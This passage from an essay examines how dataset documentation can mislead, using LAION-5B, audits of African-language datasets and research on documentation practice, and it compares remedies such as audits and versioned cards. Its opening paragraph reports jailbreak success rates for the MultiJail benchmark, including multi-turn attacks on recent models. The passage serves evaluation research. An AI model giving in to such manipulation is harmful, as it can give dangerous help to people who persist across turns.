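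A description can also become misleading even if the dataset doesn't change. MultiJail contains prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. In tests on a 2023 model, about 83% of its Swahili prompts succeeded. By 2026, newer models mostly resisted single prompts like these, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still worked 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. A dataset card recommending MultiJail as a test of safety in Swahili would have been reasonable in 2023, but a developer who relied on it now could get an excellent score for a model that is still easy to manipulate over several turns.

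### When completing the form becomes the goal

Organisations have reasons to produce documents that look better than they are. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 21 publications with evidence about how documentation works in practice. Their report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI, and several ways it goes wrong.

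Staff who are short of time sometimes copy answers from an earlier project, even when those answers describe a different system. A manager who only counts completed forms would not notice the copying. The people who write the documentation often do not benefit from it, so they have little reason to take more care.

Staff may also leave out a concern they have recognised. Some told researchers that a detailed account of ethical problems could give readers a "false sense of security". Others feared that a written record would cause legal or publicity problems if outsiders saw it. In either case, a reader can't tell whether staff left out a concern or never had one.

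Even a candid employee may have no power to change the data. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study by Miceli and colleagues, who observed how organisations document datasets for computer vision. Business demands largely determined what the documents contained, and the views of workers and the people in the data mattered much less. For example, staff who thought about labelling recognised that identity is complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into mutually exclusive racial categories.

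Documentation can omit serious problems even when it asks better questions. Labellers may know exactly where a set of categories fails, but their employer or its client decides which categories to use and what to publish. A datasheet could accurately list the racial categories without mentioning that the labellers had objected to them.

A team can even complete a quality check and then release data that failed it. Onuoha and colleagues translated safety dialogues and policy documents from English into ten African languages and asked one native speaker per language to review 20 sampled pairs. The Hausa policy documents scored 66.37 on the team's own measure of translation quality, below its threshold of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93.30. The team released the Hausa documents anyway. Twenty pairs is also a very small sample, because even if a reviewer found no errors in it, the true error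 rate could still be as high as 14%.

McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that researchers may go further, describing the harm their work could do and using that description to justify going ahead. Getting rid of documentation would not solve this, and a lack of documentation causes problems too. They cite Sambasivan and colleagues' study of 53 AI projects in India, Africa and the United States, in which poor documentation helped set off damaging chains of data problems in 20% of cases.

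### What LAION-5B's creators could not see

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the idea behind much of this work, arguing that people often treat seeing a system as if it meant being able to understand and govern it. Their essay is about algorithms, but the distinction also applies to datasets. LAION-5B, a collection of links to nearly six billion captioned web images, illustrates it.

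In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions that anyone could inspect. LAION published a datasheet, used software to flag images that were probably sexual, and warned that the collection was uncurated. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to roughly 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of these. LAION took the collection offline, but developers had already trained image generators on it.

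A more thorough datasheet would probably not have revealed the abuse images. If LAION-5B contained 3,200 of them, that is about one in 1.8 million, and someone who checked 100,000 random images would have had about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. The investigators instead used software to compare digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse material. This comparison requires access to databases that child-protection organisations control. LAION later worked with such organisations to produce a cleaned version.

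A general warning about disturbing content was accurate, but users could not tell from it which links to remove. Any documentation written by a dataset's creators has this limit, because they can report only what they have looked for and know how to recognise.

The case also supports openness. The investigators could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. They could not have done so with only the vague summaries that some companies post under California's law. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, and LAION-5B had been public for well over a year before an audience with the right tools reported the problem.

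### Ways to make the assurance deserved

Several remedies could make documentation more trustworthy, but researchers have tested them very unevenly.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Expert time and access to the data | Audits have found serious faults, but their effect on users' models is unmeasured |
| Claims that software can check | Building and maintaining the tools | Tests show that tools can read files accurately, not that readers judge datasets better |
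| Explicit "unknown" entries | A few seconds and some embarrassment | Only indirect evidence, from warnings about models |
| Dated versions | Storage and regular updates | Apparently no test of the effect on readers |
| Named maintainers | Somebody's time for years | Apparently no test of the effect on readers |

An independent audit comes closest to providing the evidence that the reader in the Bayes example thought they had. If auditors approved 60% of sound datasets but only 10% of defective ones, the 7% estimate would be correct. But approval deserves this trust only if auditors do reject most defective datasets.

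Audits take a lot of work. Onuoha and colleagues filled in 31 fields for each of 25 parts of datasets, 775 entries in total, and checked disputed facts against the paper, the repository and the files. One person assigned the ratings for each part. The audit also contradicts itself by describing NaijaOffens as dropped but including it among the 25. An audit's results should therefore be public and specific enough for others to correct.

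Readers also need to know the results of an audit. *TEDI* includes questions on whether a document mentions a dataset audit or an independent ethics review. A publisher that failed the audit and the review could still answer "yes" to both questions.

Software can check simple claims with much less effort. A program that counted the files would have taken seconds to catch the missing prompts in TukaBench and the missing folder in NaijaOffens, but it could not have judged whether XTREMESPEECH's categories made sense to Kenyans. Winecoff and Bogen also warn that an error in an automated process can return with every update, so somebody has to check the tool. A green tick beside the easy claims might make readers more confident about those nobody has checked, so repositories should display exactly what the software tested.

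When nobody can recover a fact, writing "unknown" is better than leaving a blank or guessing. Hugging Face's template fills empty sections with "More Information Needed", which makes gaps visible. But because this text appears by default, a reader cannot tell whether the creators looked for the answer and failed to find it or never looked. A better form would offer separate choices for "we looked and could not find out" and "we have not looked".

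Winecoff and Bogen recommend that every document show the date of its last update. A date helps, but a recently updated card could still describe an old version of the files. Repositories could store a checksum of the version the card describes and display a warning when the files change. Keeping old versions lets researchers repeat earlier work, though publishers should not keep public copies of illegal or private material for this purpose. In their audit of 100 popular datasets, Rondina and colleagues found no information on how publishers handled older versions.

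A named maintainer can answer questions that the card does not cover and update the card when the data change. Hugging Face's template asks for at least one contact, but the person who uploads a dataset is often not its creator and may not know the answers. Rondina and colleagues commonly found details of who supported or managed a dataset, but rarely a way to contact the owner. A PhD student who graduates and moves on will probably stop replying, so the contact for a widely used dataset should be an institution that pays someone to answer questions and maintain the card.
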